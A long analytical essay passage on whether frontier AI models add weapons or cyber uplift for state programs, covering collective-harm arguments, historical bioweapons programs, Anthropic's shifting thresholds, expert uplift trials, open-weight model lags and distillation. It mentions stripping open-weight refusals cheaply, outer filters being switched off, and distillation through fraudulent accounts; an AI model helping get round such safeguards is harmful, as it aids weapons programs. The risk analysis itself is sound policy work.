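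Frank Jackson replied to Parfit in "Which Effects?" (1997) that the two gunmen together did something wrong, but it doesn't follow that each gunman's act was wrong because of its effects. For AI developers, the dispute affects who has to act. If Parfit is right, each company may have a reason to hold back even if the others won't. But if the fault lies in what the companies do together, as Jackson's view implies, the natural remedy is a rule for the whole industry.

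Parfit's case is simpler than the developers' because neither gunman makes anything better by firing. Anthropic says that taking part reduces the total harm, because a careful company at the frontier does safety research and influences other developers. If that is true, Parfit's principle doesn't condemn Anthropic for taking part. But its defense then depends on the claim that it does good, which needs its own evidence, and no longer on the claim that its participation makes no difference.

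### Can every developer add nothing?

Suppose three developers release equally good models on the same day. The hacking unit would find 14 flaws a year with its 2023 tools alone and 50 with any one of the new models. Having the second and third models as well would not increase that number.

Write F for the number of flaws the unit finds with a given set of models. Then

F(all three) − F(any two) = 50 − 50 = 0

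F(all three) − F(none) = 50 − 14 = 36

So each developer can truthfully say that it adds nothing given what the other two have done, even though the three together add 36. Each developer is taking the other two's work as fixed, so each is making a different comparison. The three zeros therefore can't be summed to show that the industry has added nothing.

The best-known way to divide the 36 is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each developer adds across every possible order in which they could release their models one at a time. Whoever goes first adds 36 and the others add zero. Each developer goes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a share of 12. This is a reasonable way to share out responsibility, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one developer withdrew, because the unit would still find 50 flaws.

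The three zeros also depend on conditions that real developers may not meet:

- The releases have to coincide. If one company releases its model five months before the others, the unit finds about 15 extra flaws in the meantime, and that company can't claim to have added nothing. A developer at the frontier is often in this position.
- The company has to be sure of its rivals. If there is a 10% chance that both of the others would have held back or failed, its expected contribution is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 flaws. Shelly Kagan reasons in a similar way about shoppers in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). One purchase of a chicken usually changes nothing, but it has a small chance of being the one that makes the shop order another large batch.
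- The rivals' choices must not depend on the company's own. If each developer would hold back provided that the others did, as several of them suggest, then the release of each is partly a cause of the others.

The third condition makes the word "unavoidably" ambiguous in Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis. A company acting alone may be unable to avoid the risk from the other two models, even if the three companies might avoid it by acting together. The risk is unavoidable for all three only if someone they can't control, such as a developer who has already published equally good weights, would supply the same help regardless of what they agreed.

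Anthropic promises to report both a marginal and an absolute figure, but only the absolute figure would reveal the problem here. That figure, which assumes that every developer has similar models and practices, would include all 36 flaws, while the marginal figure for each company would be zero.

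## How much can a model add to a program that has its own experts?

A state's most obvious alternative to a frontier model is its own staff. Some argue that a model has nothing to teach a weapons program that already employs good scientists. Chemical and biological weapons are a good test of this, because several governments have run large programs and Anthropic has repeatedly tested its models with specialists. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence community that several states probably maintain active offensive programs of both kinds.

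### Programs that had money and staff

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that people overrate materials and written instructions. In her account, a program succeeds if its staff can build practical skill and pass it from one team to the next, which depends heavily on how the program is run.

The Soviet program was by far the largest. From the early 1970s it secretly employed tens of thousands of people, in breach of the treaty banning biological weapons, but it was still short of people with the right expertise. The government had spent decades suppressing genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, so Soviet biologists had to catch up with the West before they could design anything new. Secrecy made this harder because it isolated institutes from one another, and many scientists didn't know what colleagues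 elsewhere had already tried.

Even familiar work was hard to transfer to a new site. Ken Alibek, who ran a weapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that it took roughly four years to get a weapon ready there, although the plant had procedures and staff from an older military site. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), found that the Soviet program's ambitious genetic work had given the military little it could use by the time the program ended.

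Iraq had oil money and scientists with foreign doctorates. Between 1985 and 1991 it made thousands of litres of biological agents and loaded some of them into bombs and missile warheads. But few of its scientists had worked on weapons before, foreign suppliers refused to sell them some equipment, and disappointing their superiors was dangerous. The resulting weapons were crude and would probably have spread the agents poorly. Iraq's chemical program did much better. Its nerve agents were impure and spoiled quickly in storage, but the army used them soon after production, and Iraqi chemical attacks killed thousands of people in the 1980s.

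South Africa's Project Coast, which ran from 1981 into the 1990s, is a clearer failure. The apartheid government paid well, recruited from universities and asked few questions. *Project Coast* (2002), a history by Chandré Gould and Peter Folb, describes a program in which one army doctor, Wouter Basson, controlled the money and was almost the only person who knew what all the parts were for. The biologists produced poisons for assassins but no battlefield biological weapon.

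A model would have relieved only some of these bottlenecks. It might have helped most with the Soviet shortage of molecular biologists. It might also have helped a scientist who wasn't allowed to phone another institute, if the state had a model it trusted with its secrets. It would not have changed Basson's control of the budget or the fear in Baghdad.

The histories also give some support to the argument about states. Soviet plants made known weapons in bulk, and Iraq's chemists killed a great many people with a poor product. A program repeating what it has already done may well gain little from a model. But when a program attempts something its own people have never done, knowing that the state has experts is not enough to determine how much a model would add.

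### Can a model teach hands-on skill?

Much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by doing and can't fully write down. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, gives an example in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In 2002, scientists in New York published the method they had used to build a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Vogel found that one preparation the method relied on required a skill that even some people in that laboratory lacked. On this view, having a published recipe isn't enough to make a weapon, whether the recipe comes from a paper or a model.

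In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They start with a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They use this case and past efforts to document virus work to list what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a model can put these elements into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, much the same task that Vogel had studied. They report that the guidance was accurate and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

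The bomb is weak evidence for this, because we can't tell from one man's success how many others tried and failed, and because building an explosive is different from growing a virus. The conversations with the models are better evidence, but they show only that the instructions were right, and Vogel's point was that people with the right instructions still fail.

The historians' evidence is also limited, because all their cases come from before AI. A Soviet engineer couldn't ask a written procedure why a batch had failed, but someone with a model can describe what went wrong, attach a photograph and get a list of likely causes, which is some of what a mentor does. Models do this well on written tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions that include images, where human experts averaged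 0.22.

High scores on written tests may not carry over to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result, although its users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models in that trial are now more than a year old. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, argues that models are making parts of expert judgment cheap and available on demand, but that doing harm still requires someone to get materials and carry out the physical steps.

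The historians' objection is probably weaker for state programs than for amateurs. Trained technicians can handle equipment and know what a normal result looks like, and they may lack only experience with one particular process. They can also use advice well, since they can describe a failure precisely and try again the next day. This remains a guess, because nobody has published a laboratory trial on people like this.

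### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic once had a threshold specifically for state programs with experts. It has since reworded the threshold twice, each time altering which kinds of help count.

| Wording from | Whose gain counts | What the model must do | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantially uplift their weapons development | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
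| February 2026 | Moderately resourced threat actors, such as expert-backed teams | Help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Novel chemical and biological, far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Replace a scarce, world-leading specialist | Novel chemical and biological, about as damaging as COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave three examples of substantial uplift: designing novel weapons, "substantially accelerating existing processes", and dramatically lowering technical barriers. Under a narrower definition in an appendix, a model would cross the threshold if it let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

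The 2025 wording assumed that a program with its own experts could still gain a lot. It left out top-tier programs, because the policy covered models that might raise other teams to a world-class level but had no category for improving a team already at that level. The examples also didn't quite match the appendix. A model that halved a program's development time without making its staff more capable would fit the second example but not the appendix.

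In February 2026, Anthropic's first Risk Report under its rewritten policy no longer used the word "state" to describe the danger. Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors trying to make novel weapons.

Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May 2026, in order "to better track the threat model of concern". The test is now whether a model can replace a missing specialist, and the team must also be able to get all the way from designing an agent to using it. In one respect this is broader than before, since a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to count. In other respects it leaves out a good deal:

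- Speed alone no longer counts. A model could make an expert team twice as fast and stay below the threshold, so long as the team still needed its specialist.
- A program that already employs the specialist has nobody to replace, so its gains don't count either.
- Known weapons in expert hands fall between two thresholds. The novel-weapons threshold doesn't cover them, and the known-weapons threshold is about people with basic training. A state chemist improving an old nerve agent fits neither description, although the filters that Anthropic runs because of the lower threshold should still apply to that chemist's requests.

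The difference mattered almost immediately, with Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the model to speed up expert teams' work and "materially" raise their chances of success, which is close to the uplift the 2025 examples describe. Anthropic judged the model to be below the new threshold because it was too weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It is hard to say whether the model would have met the stricter definition in the 2025 appendix.

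Anthropic considered more than the threshold when deciding how to release the model. It released the public version, Fable 5, with extra filters on advanced biology and limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users.

### What experts gained in tests

Anthropic tests how much a model helps specialists by having experts in fields such as virology and chemical defence work out catastrophic scenarios with a version that seldom refuses. The experts rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means it adds nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides insights that few people in the world could offer.

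Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included expert testing for the threshold above the one that covers people with basic training. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, but it ruled out the higher one.

The ratings did not climb steadily in 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, reports that at least twelve experts gave Mythos Preview a median rating of 2 in April. They found that the model saved them time but did not consistently produce new insights. In June, two biology experts rated Mythos 5 at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and the chemists put it at or near that level, occasionally higher. In September, the biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, and those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and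 the third gave it a 0. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading expert.

A second kind of test measures whether a model can close the gap between a generalist and a specialist. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, gave teams the defensive problem of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled at using AI and had 16 hours. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three teams that included a plant-disease specialist, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model might be near the threshold.

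If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two of six places one time in five by chance. So the exercise can't show that generalists do better, though it does suggest that specialists had no overwhelming advantage. When Anthropic repeated it with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Every team in both exercises had the model, so the size of the gap without it is unknown.

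Teams working on harmful scenarios did less well. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found at least one critical gap in every plan. In a separate chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, with mostly moderate uplift. Their plans looked plausible on paper but ran into untested physics and problems of scale that the model could not solve.

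Models look strongest on narrow problems with a clear score. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has tested 57 leading people in its field on finding patterns in unpublished biological data and designing new sequences. Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic considers such skill necessary for designing new biological agents but far from sufficient.

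Based on all this evidence, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold. The model rarely produced ideas its users didn't already have, and it kept returning to the same design however they asked. Its plans were optimistic, and it acknowledged obstacles only when pressed. Some of its quantities were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten. It also sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, a mistake that only someone who knows the field would catch.

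An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold, but objected that the judgment relied so heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts' opinions. The chemistry ratings show how fragile such a judgment is. Scores of 3, 3 and 0 have a median of 3 and a mean of 2, so one sceptic's score can determine whether the model looks like a specialist or a time-saver. The feasibility ratings are also opinions, because nobody built what the experts designed. Anthropic adds that most of the human testing used an earlier version of the model, which may have had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one.

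The newest results are for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, quotes from another team exercise, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. An expert team wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new or which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model stayed below the threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees. But he wants Anthropic to explain what higher result would have changed its decision, and he doubts that this kind of testing will give advance warning of the model that crosses the threshold.

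### Saving time and supplying missing abilities

Experts who say a model was useful may mean that it did something they could have done themselves, only faster, or that it did something they couldn't do at all. These two kinds of help benefit a weapons program in very different ways.

The time savings appear very large, but they rest on graders' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody tried. Graders estimated that the crop-protection plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days, or 72.5 on average. The teams with Mythos 5 needed two days, which is about 36 times as fast. For the November exercise with Mythos 5.2, the estimate was 15 days, or about 7.5 times as long as the teams took. The tasks were different, so the smaller speedup doesn't mean that the newer model helps less.

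A program can save only the time it spends on work that the model speeds up. If desk work such as reading, planning and analysis takes up a share *f* of a program's schedule, and a model makes that work *s* times as fast, the share of the whole schedule saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose a program will take ten years and desk work accounts for a fifth of that. If a model speeds up desk work by a factor *s* of 36, it saves a little over 1.9 years. If *s* is 7.5, it saves about 1.7. Once the speed-up is large, its exact size hardly matters. The share of desk work matters much more. Even an infinitely fast model could save only two years, because the other eight are spent on experiments, production and testing.

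Better advice can also shorten the laboratory work by preventing some failures. If each round of experiments takes six months and the model's suggestions cut the number of rounds from eight to six, the team saves another year. Existing tests don't measure this effect. The model could also slow the work, because a team that trusts an overoptimistic plan could waste six months on it.

There is some evidence, though thinner, that models supply missing abilities. Several experts who tested Mythos 5 independently reported that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant, and Anthropic thinks it may be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. In the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. For Mythos 5.2, the figure was 27 of 32 across the two scenarios. At least in the November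 exercise, participants meant that they couldn't have done it in the 16 hours allowed, so some of them probably lacked time rather than ability.

Even a rating of 2 covers both kinds of help, saving time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Help with an unfamiliar branch of engineering may be a minor convenience for a virologist, but it could remove the main bottleneck for a small program with three virologists and no engineer. An expert who rates the model's help within their own speciality is rating it where it can add least to a program.

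The model's mistakes also limit how much it helps users who lack the expertise to catch them. Anthropic had some of its own scientists, who were not weapons specialists, try to design an agent with Mythos 5.1. The model contributed a lot to the design, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the scientists found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. In the other sessions, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while the rest carried them forward. Among chemists who tested Mythos 5, those with more expertise also got more out of it.

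In these tests, then, expertise partly substituted for the model but also made it more useful. Large gains are most likely in a program that has capable scientists but lacks one or two specialities, as the Soviet program did when it turned to genetics. A program that has every speciality it needs would mainly save time from the model.

None of the published tests included a state program with its own experts. The participants were a few dozen civilians, mostly academics, biodefence specialists and Anthropic's own staff, who had only days to work and no weapons laboratory. A state team with years of practice and its own classified data might get far more out of a model, or it might already know everything the model told the testers. These tests can't settle which is closer to the truth.

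## How close do domestic and open-weight models come to the frontier?

A state that needs more than its own experts can offer may turn to a model that no American company controls, either one built domestically or an open-weight model downloaded from the internet. The strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese. They include GLM from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Kimi from Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek's models.

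People usually measure these alternatives by how far they lag behind the frontier in time. They take an open-weight model, find the first closed model (one that people can use only through its developer) that did equally well, and count the months between the two.

Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one index and collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used a similar index from another firm in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and then GLM-5.2, which it covered in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AISI published two comparisons of cyber skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos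 5* (2026) in December.

| Source, month in 2026 | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Average of the best since January | Closed frontier, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1, overall | 3 months |
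| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, Opus 4.5 on long ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, cyber | 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The overall estimates run from three months to eight, and much of that spread comes from the measuring.

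Timing explains some of it. The lag drops when a better open-weight model comes out, then grows by one day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

The choice of tests probably matters more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. On tests that CAISI chose before seeing any results, it was eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on the answers by accident. Some public tests have also become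 so easy that they no longer separate the models. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80%.

A lag in months also hides how big the difference in ability is. CAISI borrows a method from exam marking that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

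P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, got 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 20% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 78% chance.

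This method gives each model a single ability score, so it treats two models with the same score as equally good at everything the score covers. That is a sensible way to rank models, but it can't show how two models compare at a particular program's bottleneck.

All of these estimates also start from announced models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and nobody outside the companies knows how much earlier. That may not matter much for this argument, since a state can't use an unreleased model unless it steals one.

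### Cyber and biology

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview publicly. The following months are therefore a fairly good test of how long it takes before anyone can download a similar model.

In July, open-weight models were still well short of the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading closed models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, while the open-weight Kimi K3 achieved it for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

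By autumn, the gap to the April models had nearly closed. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cites an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In December AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a June model, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

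The House committees concluded that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cyber. Epoch's figures don't really support this, since they show a lag of six to seven months. Both could be right, because the developer's finding concerned one skill and Epoch's index averages several. The closed frontier had also advanced by then, with two closed models scoring 171 on Epoch's index in October.

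Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier on long operations than on short tasks. In July, AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks that test one skill and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, though it treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. Epoch found something similar in office work when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. A hacking unit that wants an agent to work alone for days may therefore find open-weight models less adequate than their scores suggest.

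The evidence for biology is much thinner, and none of the estimates in the table covers weapons-related skills. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered far more often than the American models. But CAISI checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

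In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities found nowhere else. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's general index. If Kimi's biology skills kept pace, Anthropic's statement was out of date within about three months, but if they lagged, a state program could still gain from Fable 5. A published test of an open-weight model's expert biology skills, similar to the tests Anthropic runs on its own models, would help settle the question.

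### Which states build models and which download them

Only the United States and China have companies at or near the frontier. Mistral in France and Sberbank and Yandex in Russia also build models, but these are well behind. As far as outsiders know, Iran and North Korea have nothing close. Programs there depend on downloading open-weight models or using foreign services under false names.

Open-weight models are easy to download. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on one website. Licences are hardly an obstacle either. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot's special conditions for large businesses don't apply to internal use, and a weapons laboratory would presumably ignore the licence anyway.

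A Chinese state program is better placed than a foreign one that uses the same company's models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but its weights only in November. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, as available only through the company's service. The House committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, a state that relies on downloads would keep the weights it already has but fall further behind unless somebody else published better ones.

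### Can a weaker model do the job?

A state needs chips to run an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which most governments could afford to buy or rent. Running thousands of agents at once takes far more chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, so a state that can't get those chips benefits less from that growth. There is also little spare capacity to rent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for the text that models produce seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

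With a cheaper model, a hacking unit can make more attempts on the same budget. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A million dollars would buy about 12,000 attempts with Opus or 840,000 with DeepSeek, although the DeepSeek model usually gets less far.

More attempts can make up for a weaker model, within limits. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If attempts are independent and Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 61% for nine attempts and 72% for twelve. So a state might need about ten runs of Kimi K3 to match one run of the best closed models, though one success in ten is a very small sample and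 the real number could be quite different. On a real network, the failed attempts might also alert defenders. Repetition doesn't help with tasks the model can't do at all, such as the most serious browser attacks in July.

Attackers don't need a strong model to breach some targets. The House committees describe an attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks this autumn and who, according to public reports, used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

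Skilled staff can also improve an open-weight model, for instance by training it further on the state's own data. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A top-tier program would make that effort, while a low-capability one might not even get the model to run well. How closely an open-weight model can substitute for a frontier model therefore depends on the state using it.

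An open-weight model also comes without working safeguards, and nobody monitors its use. In CAISI's test of ten exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. The House committees put the cost of removing such a model's remaining refusals at a few thousand dollars. If a closed service would block a program's questions, an open-weight model that is six months behind but always answers may be more useful to that program.

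The published lags leave this advantage out. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters before measuring their abilities, so it compared GLM-5.2 with versions the public can't get. A state that has to work around those filters would find the gap narrower than the published lags. Still, a developer can't use the narrower gap to leave states out of its safety case. To leave them out, it needs to show that states would gain little *even if the safeguards failed*, which calls for the comparison with the filters off. If states gain little only because the filters get in their way, the developer has a reason to keep the filters strong.

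### What is a few months' lead worth?

If a state would get an ability from an open-weight model in eight months anyway, access to the frontier model gives it that ability eight months early. Roughly,

added harm = (harm per month with the frontier model − harm per month with the alternative) × months of lag

An eight-month lead may matter very little to a slow weapons program. Eight months is about 7% of a ten-year schedule, and the program saves that time only if it was waiting for the answer. If a frontier model solves a production problem two years before the program reaches production, it saves no time, because an open-weight model would have solved the problem well before then. The lead can matter more to an intelligence service that is preparing for a war next spring, or to one that can copy a rival's files now, before the rival repairs its systems.

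A state with steady access to the newest closed models stays some months further ahead than it would be using open-weight models. Open-weight models catch up with each closed model, but by then developers have released better closed ones.

How much those months matter depends heavily on what defenders do with them. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She notes that the cost of matching any given ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Permanently keeping a given ability from spreading would therefore take increasingly intrusive controls, which Toner expects to fail. She would rather delay the spread and use the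 time to adapt. Power companies could learn what attacks to expect, software makers could build the newest models into their defences, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines.

The delay removes a larger share of the danger when defenders can repair flaws quickly. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders start repairs on the day of its release and need six months to finish. A hostile state that uses the model from the first day has six months to attack. If it has to wait five months for an open-weight equivalent, it has one month. If the repairs instead take three years, as they might for old equipment in power stations, the state has 36 months without the delay and 31 with it. The delay prevents five months of attacks in both cases, but it removes most of the danger only in the first. In general, the number of months of attacks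 prevented equals the delay or the repair time, whichever is shorter.

The buffer protects people only from attackers who don't have the frontier model yet. Toner was writing mainly about terrorists, but if a state is already using the closed model, defenders have no head start against it, however far behind the open-weight models are. A developer who says that states could have got the same help by waiting a few months is also conceding that defenders could have used that time to prepare.

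Toner admits that the buffer may turn out too short, for instance if progress is very fast or if somebody finds a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models already in circulation. Security fixes can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for six releases and at about $1,000 each. This danger does not depend on closed frontier models, because an open-weight model can already produce the attacks.

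Fixing weaknesses takes longer in biology than in software. Some of the measures Toner lists, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, would also do little against a state that can make its own. A delay of a few months therefore probably improves safety less in biology than in software.

### Are the alternatives independent of the developer?

The argument that states gain little from a frontier model holds only if they would have their alternatives no matter what the developer did. The lag estimates can't show this because they don't explain why the Chinese models are so close to the frontier.

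One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. This is much cheaper than having experts write the training material. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its owner's terms, through accounts that hide who is asking.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case in the report, a distillation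 case, involved Fable- or Mythos-class models. The House committees say that federal investigations also found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and false accounts to collect American models' outputs.

It is hard to say how much the distillation helped. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) each, they would total 32 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions a large model trains on. But developers use this kind of material late in training, when a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour a lot. The difference between DeepSeek's share and MiniMax's suggests that the companies depended on Claude to different degrees.

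Distillation also has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at building exploits than its other results implied. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of public versions of American models, which block most such requests and so provide few examples to copy. The autumn models still caught up with the April ones, whether through distillation or some other method.

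Distillation can make a frontier model's contribution look smaller than it is. Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier but would be ten months behind without distillation. A developer that measures the lag today would conclude that its model gives a state a six-month lead. If nobody could distill frontier models, the lead would be ten months. The state gained the other four months from the frontier indirectly, through a Chinese company that distilled frontier models. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real ones.

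A single developer's contribution is harder to determine, because distillers can choose among models. If Anthropic stopped every fraudulent account, Moonshot could send its questions to OpenAI's models instead and might lose only a little. The Chinese models may therefore depend a lot on the American frontier as a whole but hardly at all on any one company in it. This is the same problem as with the three developers who each add nothing. It is also why blocking distillation works better when developers do it together.

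Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing Chinese companies of copying Claude. They offer similar services for much less money, and the accusation makes them look less impressive and strengthens the case for restricting them. The figures come from Anthropic's account records, which outsiders can't inspect. But the accusation also creates a problem for Anthropic, because the more its rivals' models derive from Claude, the harder it is for Anthropic to call their risks unavoidable in a marginal risk analysis.

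## Can stolen weights count as alternative access?

A state that steals a frontier model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation it would get from distillation, and can use it without outer filters or a company recording its questions. This does not necessarily mean that the state gains nothing from the public product, or that the people designing the product's safeguards can ignore that state.

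If a state has already stolen a model's weights, a weapons laboratory that runs a current copy on its own machines has little use for a filtered version of the same model. Whether this excuses the developer depends on whose weights the state stole.

### Whose weights?

Suppose a state has stolen developer A's model, and developer B is deciding whether its own safety case can leave that state out. B can treat the stolen model like any other alternative, but it must show that A's model is as good as B's at the relevant task and that the state would have had it whatever B did.

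If the state stole B's model, anything the copy adds to the state's weapons work is uplift from B's model. Citing the theft as a reason to ignore states would be circular, because B would be using one harm from its model to excuse another.

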